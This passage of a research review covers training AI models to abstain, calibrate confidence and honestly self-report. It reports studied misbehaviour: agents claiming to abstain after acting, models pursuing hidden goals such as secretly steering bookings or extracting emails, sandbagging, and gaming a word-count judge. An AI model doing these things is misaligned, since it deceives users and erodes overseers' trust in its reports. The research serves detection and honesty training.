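|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46.2% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 40.9% |

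Of the two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and abstained on 65.4% of the others, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% and abstained on 79.0%. Every other model, like Gemini, was better at acting than at abstaining.

In about 18% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent withheld the action but never told the user why. In 2.6%, it took the action or delivered the result but claimed to have abstained. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem appeared during the task, 74% of the failures involved an agent that continued after a tool had returned the relevant information.

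### Good abstention on text does not ensure good abstention in agents

Two comparisons with results described earlier suggest that recognizing ignorance on text questions is only weakly linked to abstaining as an agent. GPT-4o was much better than Gemini 3 Flash on the text questions, but as agents the two models abstained about equally often when they could do the paired task (40.9% and 43.4%).

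The other comparison uses newer models. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 pairs of feasible and infeasible tasks that differ only in the environment, not the request. GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 78.3% of the infeasible tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 81.7%, a difference of two tasks. But GPT-6 Astra guessed far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Omniscience's factual questions.

These comparisons cover only four models, and the text and agent tests involve different reasons for abstaining. A model may abstain when it cannot recall a date but fail to abstain when a database contradicts a file. Rankings also differ between agent tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on *AgentAbstain*, but its paired accuracy on the HERA tasks was 35.0%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

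### Recognizing the problem and continuing anyway

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that notice a problem also stop. They altered tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which agents work at a computer's command line, to make them impossible or unclear. In one task, the agent must recover eleven records when only five ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the problem in 54 of 64 tasks (84%), but it also avoided inventing a result, formally abandoned the task and gave the right reason in only 26 (41%). Reasoning models show a similar gap on math questions with missing information, and *AbstentionOPSD* nearly closed that gap by training on one question. Whether that training would also help agents is unknown.

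Chen and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing the model's *harness* (the prompts and control software around it) but not its weights. An automated search for better harnesses raised the strict score from 45% to 94% on the tasks used in the search. A similar search on customer service tasks raised the score from 42% to 61%, but the score on 32 new customer service tasks stayed at 25%. The share of feasible tasks the agent completed fell from 59% to 28%. When the search also rewarded completing feasible tasks, completion stayed at 59%, but the score on the new impossible tasks rose only to 31%, a gain of two tasks.

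HERA's harness transferred much better. Luo and colleagues developed it with GPT-5.6 Luna, repeatedly generating new tasks that exposed the current harness's failures. They accepted a new harness only if neither abstention nor paired accuracy fell on a separate validation set. On new subject domains, the share of infeasible tasks on which the agent abstained rose from 61.7% to 83.3%, and the share of feasible tasks it completed rose from 68.3% to 76.7%. Adding only an instruction to abstain raised abstention to 68.3% but lowered completion to 63.3%.

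The same harness raised abstention in all 19 other models tested, by 15.3 percentage points on average. The training and test tasks came from the same generation process, though, which may have made transfer easier than in the customer service experiment. Anyone training a model's weights for agent abstention should compare the result with a good harness as well as with a prompt. The harness roughly doubled the typical API bill.

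### Searching instead of abstaining

An agent that can search may answer a factual question from memory, search for the answer, or abstain. ConfRAG searches when the model abstains, so a model that abstains too often would also search too often. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognize when they need a tool, and measured their stated judgments separately from their actions. This self-awareness correlated strongly with success, but was much weaker on tasks the agents could solve from memory.

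*SAAS* (2026) trains agents to avoid unnecessary searches. During training, the model answers each question several times with search and several times without. Comparing the results shows whether the model currently needs search for that question, and the reward penalizes searches it doesn't need. The method repeats this comparison throughout training because the model may later be able to answer the question from memory.

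Even a good search may not find the answer. One agent was trained with reinforcement learning designed to reward abstaining in such cases. It was asked how many miles of highway there are in the city where China's Yongle Emperor greeted a certain guest. The agent identified the city as Nanjing but found only the density of its highways and the number of major roads. It considered guessing 210 miles, then replied that it did not have enough information.

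### Abstention rewards for search agents

That training method is AWA-RL, from Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Before training, the developer estimates the probability *p* that the model will answer each question correctly, counting anything below 5% as 5%. Abstaining on that question then earns

1 − *p*^γ

where γ, the "courage" setting, is between 0 and 1. If *p* is 0.3 and γ is 1, abstaining earns 0.70, much more than the expected 0.30 for answering. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns only 0.21, so answering is better. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 therefore reduces the break-even probability from 50% to about 25%. The method also lowers the abstention reward when the model abstains more often than these estimates predict, and raises it when the model abstains less often.

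*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) needs no estimates before training. The model tries each question eight times, and abstaining earns a reward of 0.5 only if none of the attempts is right. This reward is mostly off early in training, while the model is still learning to search. Later, it stays off for questions on which the model's answers vary widely, since the model may still be exploring ways to solve them.

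Both studies trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The table compares each method with reinforcement learning that gives no reward for abstaining. The shares of wrong answers and BAPO's abstention rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Method and test dataset | Used in reinforcement learning? | Right | Wrong | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
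| BAPO, HotpotQA | Yes | 60% → 58% | 40% → 29% | 13% |
| BAPO, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Yes | 60% → 57% | 41% → 32% | 11% |
| BAPO, MuSiQue | No | 30% → 30% | 71% → 47% | 24% |
| BAPO, Bamboogle | No | 58% → 58% | 42% → 36% | 6% |
| AWA-RL, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Yes | 59% → 51% | 38% → 15% | 34% |
| AWA-RL, MuSiQue | Yes | 39% → 40% | 61% → 47% | 14% |
| AWA-RL, HotpotQA | No | 67% → 68% | 32% → 22% | 10% |

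On all three new datasets, the agents gave fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. Abstaining more often regardless of the question would have reduced both, so the agents were choosing well when to abstain. However, the new datasets were similar to the training data. Their questions also required combining facts, and the agents used the same kind of Wikipedia search as in training. HotpotQA questions may also have been among the search examples that the AWA-RL model imitated before reinforcement learning. AWA-RL's prompt also tells the agent that it may reply "not enough information", so the results don't show what it would do if it weren't told this.

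Simpler rewards were easy to exploit. Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining made a model trained without the imitation stage abstain on 99.9% of questions. After the imitation stage, a reward of 0.2 led to 24% abstention. Replacing 30% of the training questions with unanswerable ones led to 52% abstention without the imitation stage and 2% with it. The right share of unanswerable questions therefore depends on the model's earlier training as well as its size.

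### Predicting success from the agent's whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, leave the agent unchanged and train a separate predictor of whether its run succeeded. The predictor uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote at each step. It summarizes them in 48 features of four kinds:

- how confidence changes from one step to the next
- how much confidence varies within a step
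- confidence at the first and last steps
- the length of the run, such as the number of steps and tokens

The predictor turns these features into a probability as a linear probe does. On GPQA's difficult science questions, the most useful features were confidence at the first and last steps, while on SimpleQA the useful features were more varied.

To test transfer, the researchers trained the predictor on one dataset and applied it unchanged to another. Each cell below shows results for both a predictor trained on the test dataset and the transferred one. HLE is a set of very hard expert questions, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer.

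| Training → test dataset | AUROC: trained there / transferred | ECE: trained there / transferred |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.729 / 0.732 | 0.082 / 0.070 |
| SimpleQA → StrategyQA | 0.665 / 0.681 | 0.055 / 0.064 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.706 / 0.629 | 0.102 / 0.304 |
| MMLU-Pro → MATH-500 | 0.816 / 0.792 | 0.048 / 0.081 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.644 / 0.645 | 0.031 / 0.504 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.665 / 0.689 | 0.055 / 0.028 |

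Transfer worked well between the factual datasets and from MMLU-Pro to StrategyQA. The researchers suggest that the transfer to StrategyQA worked because it and MMLU-Pro both have short, fixed answer formats. They attribute the failure on HLE to different patterns of reasoning, but the predictor ranked HLE runs as well as one trained on HLE did. A simpler explanation is that its estimates reflected the success rate on MMLU-Pro, which was probably far too high for HLE. RLCR's confidence had the same problem on SimpleQA.

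The researchers then trained a predictor on all seven question datasets together and tested it on GAIA, whose open-ended tasks require planning and tools. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a predictor trained on GAIA itself. But its AUROC was lower, at 0.647 against 0.686, and its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The predictor's average confidence was roughly right for GAIA, but it had only a limited ability to pick out failed runs.

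The predictor can warn a user not to trust a finished result. Because it needs the whole run as input, it can't prevent an irreversible action halfway through unless a developer adapts it to unfinished runs.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to abstain or state its confidence only on question answering, and then tested the model's own decisions as an agent. The search agents also trained on questions, but they used search during training. The GAIA test moves from question datasets to broader tasks, but the agent itself had no new training. *MIRROR* (2026) offers a way to measure part of this transfer. It tests whether a model's calibration in a subject carries over to tasks that need the same skill, and whether self-knowledge guides action.

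A direct experiment could work as follows:

1. Train copies of one model on the same questions without tools. One copy learns to abstain when it doesn't know a fact, another learns to abstain when information is missing, and a third learns to state calibrated confidence. A control copy trains on ordinary answers, which would show whether any further training changes how the model uses tools.
2. Give each copy, and the original model with an abstention instruction, the task pairs from *AgentAbstain* in three forms. In the easiest, a text question contains all the relevant facts and asks whether the task can go ahead. In the next, the model reads a record of tool calls up to the point where an agent should stop, and chooses the next action. In the hardest, it carries out the task from the beginning.
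3. Use the same harness throughout, run each task several times, and test with and without the instruction. Record correct and false abstentions, completed tasks and irreversible actions taken before the agent stopped.

If training helped with the text question but not with the choice of next action, the model's judgment would not have transferred to actions. If it helped with both but not with the full task, the agent may not be looking for the evidence or may be acting before finding it. The copy trained on missing information should improve most when a request omits a detail. The copy trained on unknown facts should also be tested with search, to see whether it looks for an answer before giving up.

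## From admitting factual errors to disclosing hidden goals

One kind of honesty training on short questions has carried over to agents. After GPT-4.1 learned to admit that it had just given a wrong answer, it also revealed goals that it had been instructed to hide.

Admitting a falsehood is a different skill from recognizing ignorance. To admit that a statement was false, a model only has to report information it already has, but to abstain out of ignorance, it first has to detect that it lacks the answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, and larger models scored higher on accuracy but not on honesty.

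### Self-report fine-tuning

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, introduced *self-report fine-tuning*:

1. GPT-4.1 writes 385 high-school questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. One question asks for the term for cell death caused by injury or disease. The right answer is necrosis, and the wrong one is apoptosis.
2. Each question appears twice in the training data, once with each answer. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.
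3. Supervised fine-tuning on these 770 conversations teaches the model both the answers and the replies. It therefore learns to give some wrong answers and to admit them.

Li and colleagues then gave the model tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, with a secret goal in the system prompt and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one task, the model booked travel for a conference while secretly favoring American Airlines despite its higher prices. In another, it acted as a tutor while trying to obtain the user's email address. Control runs had no secret goal.

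After each run, the model answered multiple-choice questions about its goals and conduct. The table gives Li and colleagues' F1 scores for detecting a secret goal from the replies, with the range across two questions on each topic. In the last column, the trained model answered questions about the untrained model's runs.

| Topic of the question | Untrained | Trained | Trained, questioned about untrained model's runs |
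|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals | 0.00–0.02 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Honesty and transparency | 0.03–0.13 | 0.84 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Compliance | 0.02–0.13 | 0.81–0.89 | 0.70–0.87 |
| Harm | 0.00 | 0.32–0.55 | 0.22–0.51 |

On the best question, the trained model falsely claimed a secret goal in at most 1% of control runs. Such controls are essential because some models often confess falsely. *Did You Lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar behavior on 17% to 27% of questions.

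Further questioning recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the secret goals from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the untrained model. Giving the trained model an innocent cover story made no difference on three of the four tasks. However, the training didn't stop it from pursuing the goals.

The secret goal was always in the prompt, so the model could reveal it by repeating text it had just read. A goal that a model acquired in training may be harder to report. Lies learned in training were harder to detect when Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that do not read a model's reasoning. The detectors' median balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told models to lie but only 0.50 to 0.65 when they had been trained to.

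Disclosing the goal also meant disobeying the system prompt, so the model might have become less obedient rather than more honest. In a separate test where the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. But when Li and colleagues reversed 10% of the admissions in the training data, disclosure fell. The wrong answers that caused the drop in obedience were still in the data, so disobedience alone is unlikely to explain the transfer.

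### Why the model had to learn to give wrong answers

Li and colleagues also trained a version only on the admissions, with the wrong answers included in the conversation but not as training targets. This version revealed no details of the secret goals on any task. Training on the admissions alone had little to correct, because the untrained model already judged about 98% of supplied answers correctly when asked whether they were true. Training the model to give wrong answers but not to admit them reduced that figure to about 73%, so the admission training had more errors to correct.

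Another experiment used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to call its usual answer false and the correct answer true removed most of the transfer. Training it to call its usual answer true and the correct answer false restored much of the transfer, even though these replies were factually wrong. The behavior that transferred was therefore closer to reporting what the model believes than to reporting what is true.

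Instructions in the training prompts also affected disclosure. When these prompts told the model to admit factual mistakes, the trained model revealed no details on two of the four tasks. The instruction could explain the model's admissions, so training on them was less likely to change its behavior elsewhere. A broader instruction to value honesty above all else increased disclosure on two tasks. Adding an equal amount of ordinary training data did no harm.

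### Supplied errors or the model's own

A model trained to give wrong answers is a poor basis for a product. In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this problem by training GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes it already made. They sampled ten answers to each MMLU-Pro question, kept questions that the model got right 40% to 80% of the time, and compared three sources of answers:

- *Supplied errors* are wrong options that the model never chose.
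- *Own errors* are wrong answers from the model's samples.
- *All samples* are all ten of the model's answers, right and wrong.

The version with supplied errors and the version with the model's own errors used the same questions, wording and number of examples. Each version had a multiple-choice set of 1,188 examples and a free-form set of 976.

They first tested whether the models would admit errors under pressure. They put a right or wrong answer to a new MMLU-Pro question into the conversation as if the model had given it, then asked the model whether the answer was truthful. The score is the confession rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones, so a model that always confesses scores zero.

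Without pressure, all the models confessed reliably. When told to defend their answers, all but the untrained model still confessed reliably. When told to argue for their answers and conceal any mistakes, the model trained on supplied errors still scored 48 points, while the model trained on its own errors and the untrained model both scored 5.

The gap was even larger on the two tutoring tasks, in which the model secretly tried to obtain an email address or promote a link. The model trained on supplied errors nearly always admitted to a secret goal when asked directly, and was the only one that reliably revealed the goal under open-ended questioning. Training on all samples also transferred much less well.

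But training on supplied errors made the model much less factually accurate. On SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, the model trained on supplied errors got 48% wrong, compared with 11% for the one trained on its own errors and 9% for the untrained model. (The write-up's introduction instead describes the untrained model's error rate as essentially zero.) The model from the original study got 43% wrong.

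The original study found no significant loss on three difficult tests of science, math and general knowledge when the model was told to reason step by step. The damage may therefore be mostly limited to short factual answers like those in the training data, but these are the answers that abstention training is meant to make more reliable.

### Two explanations that failed

Chaurasia and colleagues first considered whether the model believes its own mistakes. If it does, training it to call them false would not teach it to report a known falsehood. They made two sets of the model's own errors, matched for difficulty. The model gave the wrong answer in an average of 13% of its samples in one set and 65% in the other. If belief were the problem, training on the errors it made less often should have transferred better. But both sets gave nearly the same results on hidden goals, far below those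 for supplied errors.

This test was small and used only one measure. It also couldn't fully rule out belief, because the model never gave the supplied answers, and an answer it gives 13% of the time may differ in an important way from one it never gives.

The results also count against the other hypothesis, that training a model on its own errors teaches only a narrow reflex to disown its answers. A model with that reflex should reject its own wrong answers but not other wrong answers. Both models rejected 89% of wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gives. The model trained on its own errors also rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other model. It had learned to admit factual errors in general, but this did not carry over to disclosing hidden goals.

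Chaurasia and colleagues hypothesize that the model carries over a habit of reporting in line with its beliefs. The experiments of Li and colleagues point to a related explanation, in which supplied errors teach the model to say things it would otherwise treat as false, and the admissions then correct this dishonesty. A model's own errors introduce no such dishonesty, whether it holds them weakly or strongly, so there is less to correct. This would also explain why supplied errors had no effect in the original study when the model saw them but didn't learn to write them.

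If this is right, the transfer and the factual errors have the same cause and may be hard to separate. One version of the training in the original study offers a possible compromise. The prompts told the model to answer falsely, but the model was trained only on the admissions. This partly restored disclosure without teaching the model to write false answers. The effect of this version on factual accuracy needs testing.

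All the follow-up results come from GPT-4.1, mostly from one training run per version, and the model's internals are not available for study. The comparison also doesn't show that supplied text is better in general. In long-form writing, training models on their own answers worked best for teaching them to leave out doubtful claims.

### Transfer to other kinds of dishonesty

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models trained to avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They fine-tuned the models on examples of honesty unrelated to these subjects. After this training, one Qwen3 model revealed 73% of the relevant facts across ten responses per question, up from 26%. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so the model must have known them already.

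However, training on ordinary chat data also made the models more truthful, though by less, so some of the effect may come from weakening the censorship rather than from teaching honesty. In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on its own reasoning about the gender of blog authors, with either right or wrong conclusions. Both kinds of training reduced the model's use of official Chinese framing on questions about censored subjects by about 14 percentage points. An honesty experiment therefore needs a control model trained on similar data without the honest replies.

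Training a model to recognize lies has transferred less well than training it to admit errors. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labeled examples from 12 settings in which models contradicted their earlier answers, hid their abilities or gave false reasons for a choice. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half the types of lie to answer "Did you lie?" after reading a conversation, then tested them on the other half.

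Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than prompting. Adding more types of lie to the training data didn't help. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a prompt alone. Transfer depended on surface similarity between types of lie. Training on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters helped detect deliberate mistakes in chess, since both involve a claimed lack of ability, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

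The model may not have known that some of these lies were false. In one setting, a star beside a wrong option led the model to choose it, and the model then gave an unrelated reason for its choice. If the computation that produced the explanation had no information about the star's effect, training could not teach the model to report it. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter of them changed when a second model reviewed them. Self-report fine-tuning was an easier test in one respect, because the secret goal that the model had to report was always written in its prompt.

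### Confession training

OpenAI has tried using reinforcement learning to reward models for honesty in a report separate from their original response. After the model responds, a system message asks it to list what a good response should have done, whether its response did so, and any uncertainties. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the reward for this *confession* depends only on its honesty. Admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the original response.

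Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating has the higher expected reward. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest one earns more if the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should usually be easy to achieve, because the model can show the judge how it cheated.

One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence to make it seem to have the required 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the responses, but the model's confessions became more accurate and eventually covered nearly all the failures.

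Barak and colleagues then tested confessions on kinds of misbehavior outside the training data. Training made the model more likely to report that its misbehavior had caused it to fail a specific requirement, but changed its confessions little when it had not misbehaved. Results varied between tests and appeared to get worse on *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. In most sandbagging cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a penalty for scoring too well.

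This is evidence of transfer, but not necessarily of greater honesty. The tests led the model to misbehave in its original response, but they may not have given it a reason to lie in the confession. The training may only have made its reports more thorough. A test in which the untrained model gives dishonest confessions would help separate these explanations.

### What this means for abstention

Confessions were more likely to be wrong when the model had misunderstood the task than when it had misbehaved intentionally. A model that has misunderstood the task lacks the information it needs to report its mistake. The same limit applies to factual questions, where a model can honestly affirm a wrong answer that it believes.

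Honesty training and abstention training may therefore need different labels. Abstention labels usually come from an answer key, so they teach a model to say "I don't know" even when it consistently gives the same wrong answer. In the experiment with very hard questions, basing labels on the answer key instead of the model's beliefs removed most of the transfer to disclosing hidden goals. A developer who wants both behaviors should test them separately.

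Training a model on its own errors may be more useful for abstention, even though it did little to increase disclosure of hidden goals. It preserved factual accuracy, and the model admitted more of its errors on new questions. To find out whether this reflects better judgment or only a greater readiness to say "no", a developer would also need to measure how often the model says its correct answers are wrong.

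## From English to other languages

Nearly all of the training described so far used English questions. A model trained to answer "I don't know" in English may answer fewer questions correctly in another language, which would make a confidence threshold that suits English wrong there. Its activations may also represent ignorance differently in that language, so that the pattern that triggers "I don't know" in English doesn't appear.

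Suppose a model reliably answers Birkbeck College when asked in English where Rosalind Franklin worked after King's College London, but names a different college each time it is asked in Khmer. The honest response is to give the answer in English and admit uncertainty in Khmer. If the model can recall the fact by first working through the question in English, it should give the answer in Khmer too. But a developer who only translated the English training data would teach the model to guess in Khmer, so the labels for each language need to come from the model's own answers in that language.

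Gaps like this seem to be common. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued a model's training on Persian text that never mentioned the subjects of the test facts, so the model could have learned those facts only in English. The transfer score was 39.9%, so the model could access some of its English knowledge in Persian, but not most of it.

### How calibration varies by language

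Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families on translated MMLU questions in 15 languages. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option. The table compares English with the average of the other languages for five of the models.

| Model | ECE: English / others | AUROC: English / others |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.05 / 0.23 | 0.80 / 0.64 |
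| Aya | 0.21 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.16 / 0.21 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.82 / 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.56 |

Calibration was worse outside English in every model family except Olmo3, and discrimination was worse in all eight. LLaMA3 was underconfident in other languages, so a threshold chosen in English would make it abstain too often there. Aya, built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, slightly more so outside English.

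Some of LLaMA3's figures are hard to reconcile. In Chinese, its accuracy was 23%, its ECE 0.42 and its AUROC 0.51, which should give a Brier score of about 0.35, but the published score is 0.20. The AUROC gap is probably more reliable, though part of it comes from the model's lower accuracy. LLaMA3 got 27% of the Yoruba questions right, and guessing among four options would give 25%, so most of its right answers must have been lucky guesses, which no confidence signal could identify.

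Lower accuracy doesn't seem to fully explain why calibration is worse outside English. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) measured the internal and stated confidence of 23 open models in seven languages. The models were best calibrated in English, although the difference from French was not statistically significant. Language was still associated with calibration after controlling for accuracy.

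A model's earlier layers may hold some of the calibration that its final output lacks in other languages. Zhou and colleagues found that calibration in English improved up to the final layer. In most other languages it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse, which suggests that the last layers are adapted to English. However, ECE could be lower at an earlier layer only because the overall confidence there happens to suit harder questions.

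### Abstention methods in low-resource languages

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of abstention across languages. It tested methods developed in English on machine-translated questions in eight languages with a lot of training text and seven with little, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali. Performance was up to 20.5% lower in the second group. Asking the model for a confidence score failed completely in that group, where Aya 13B gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

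Their remedy needs no training. The model proposes an answer, writes three reviews of it in languages related to the question's language, and then uses the reviews to decide whether the answer is true. It abstains if it decides the answer is false. The table gives *abstain accuracy*, the share of translated MMLU questions on which the model correctly chose whether to answer or abstain.

| Method | Aya 13B: high-resource / low-resource | GPT-4: high-resource / low-resource |
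|---|---|---|
| Asking for confidence | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.43 / 0.49 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.54 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.47 |
| Reviews in the question's language | 0.51 / 0.55 | 0.73 / 0.61 |
| Reviews in English | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.62 |
| Reviews in random languages | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.70 / 0.63 |
| Reviews in related languages | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.68 |

For both models, reviews in related languages worked best in low-resource languages. With GPT-4, they beat the best earlier method by about six points (the 9.2% improvement Feng and colleagues report is relative), but an 11-point gap remained between the two groups of languages.

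Abstain accuracy can't show why the methods got worse. If a model never abstains, its abstain accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy, so a model that gets 80% of questions right in Spanish and 50% in Tamil scores 30 points lower in Tamil without any change in how it decides when to abstain. Lower ordinary accuracy could explain some of the drop after instruction tuning, the only method here that involves training.

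*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) also uses several languages to decide when to abstain, by checking whether a model's answers agree across them. It reports accuracy gains of 71.2% for Bengali and 15.5% for English. Both methods use a model's knowledge in other languages, but they need several model calls per question.

### Do internal signals carry over?

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, tested whether a linear probe trained in one language works in another. Their main test paired questions such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" with false-premise versions, such as the same question about Google. They translated the pairs from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. They also made tests with invented entities and with true and false statements. They used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 72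 billion parameters.

The probes transferred best in the middle and upper-middle layers. Even in the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy of a probe trained on English fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer lost less accuracy when applied to other languages.

Much of the loss came from a shift in the activations between languages. Suppose an English probe scores questions with true premises +1 on average and those with false premises −1, with the boundary at zero. In Khmer, the averages are −1 and −3. The two kinds of question are just as far apart, but the probe classifies nearly all of them as having false premises. *Mean shifting* corrects this by adding the difference between the average English and Khmer activations to every Khmer activation, which raises each score in this example by 2.

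Mean shifting recovered much of the lost accuracy. *Linear projection* recovered nearly all of it by also allowing for rotation and stretching. It finds the matrix *W* that minimizes

‖*X*ₑ − *X*ₖ*W*‖²

where each row of *X*ₑ holds the activations for an English question and the same row of *X*ₖ holds those for its Khmer translation. Multiplying new Khmer activations by *W* makes them usable by the English probe. Neither method changes the language model, though the projection needs a set of translated questions.

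These tests isolate differences in how the model represents the signal in each language, because a false premise is false in every language. They don't cover facts the model knows in only one language, where mean shifting could do harm. Suppose known questions score +1 and unknown ones −1 in both languages, but the model knows 80% of the answers in English and 20% in Khmer. The average scores are +0.6 and −0.6, so mean shifting would add 1.2 to every Khmer score. Unknown questions would move to +0.2, and the probe would classify them as known. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary text gives a good approximation of the shift, so a developer could avoid this problem by estimating the shift from such text.

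They also fine-tuned models to translate questions, without answers or labels showing which questions were answerable. Training Qwen2.5-7B to translate from Khmer to English raised probe accuracy by 2.3% on average in the best layer, to 88%. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on other language pairs raised probe accuracy in the upper layers by more than 10%. The gains extended to languages outside the translation pair. But these gains in probe accuracy don't show that the models abstained more appropriately.

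The models often failed to use the signal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handled only 20% of false-premise questions correctly in Vietnamese, but 44% with a hint that the premise might be false. In Lao, the hint raised its score only from 0.7% to 2.0%. This test had no questions with true premises, so part of the gain may come from the hint making the model more likely to object to any premise.

### How thin the direct evidence is

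No published study appears to have used only English data to train a model to abstain or state its confidence, and then measured correct and false abstention in other languages. The closest results come from other kinds of training.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on general instruction data in high-resource languages and tested them in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was not in the training data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Gemma 2 2B's average ECE across all 42 languages rose from 0.05 to 0.32 after training on one dataset, while its average accuracy rose only from 33% to 37%.

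*Label smoothing* prevented most of this damage. Training normally teaches the model to give 100% probability to the next token in the example. Label smoothing spreads a small share of that target, here 10%, evenly over all tokens. With smoothing, Gemma's ECE after the same training was 0.04, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training in one set of languages can therefore raise or lower confidence in others. But Huang and colleagues measured answer probabilities rather than stated confidence, and they don't report whether smoothing helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

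Reinforcement learning may transfer better. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models separately in eleven languages with a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that much of the improvement in one language carried over to the others. Transfer to Swahili and Telugu was weaker. English was often not the best language to train in, and for two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali helped Chinese most. These gains were in solving tasks, so it is still unknown whether abstention would transfer in the same way.

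Developers publish little about how models' honesty varies by language. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on multilingual factual hallucinations, and its card for Claude Opus 4.6 has one on multilingual factual honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no such section and lists only two tests under multilingual performance. How readily a model expresses doubt may also vary by language. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's July research, reports that Claude tends to carry out requests in Indonesian without mentioning its uncertainty.

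### Error detectors in 14 languages

Training in many languages clearly helps models that detect errors. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) built PsiloQA, a dataset of about 64,000 training answers in 14 languages in which GPT-4o marked the unsupported words. They trained a small multilingual model on all the languages and compared it with copies trained on one language each. The table gives average precision, out of 100, for finding the marked words.

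| Test language | Trained on that language only | Trained on all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 82.8 | 84.9 |
| Spanish | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 70.7 |
| Basque | 49.8 | 65.3 |
| Hindi | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| Swedish | 83.7 | 84.0 |

The joint detector scored higher in all 14 languages. It was also trained on far more data (Basque, for example, had only 2,000 to 2,500 examples), so the gain may come from the amount of data as well as the mix of languages. Its training included every test language, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer to a new one.

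Detection is also a different task from abstention. The detector checks an answer against a Wikipedia passage, while a model deciding whether to abstain must judge what it can recall. Rykov and colleagues removed refusals from the data, so the detector had no examples of a model declining to answer.

### Designing a direct test

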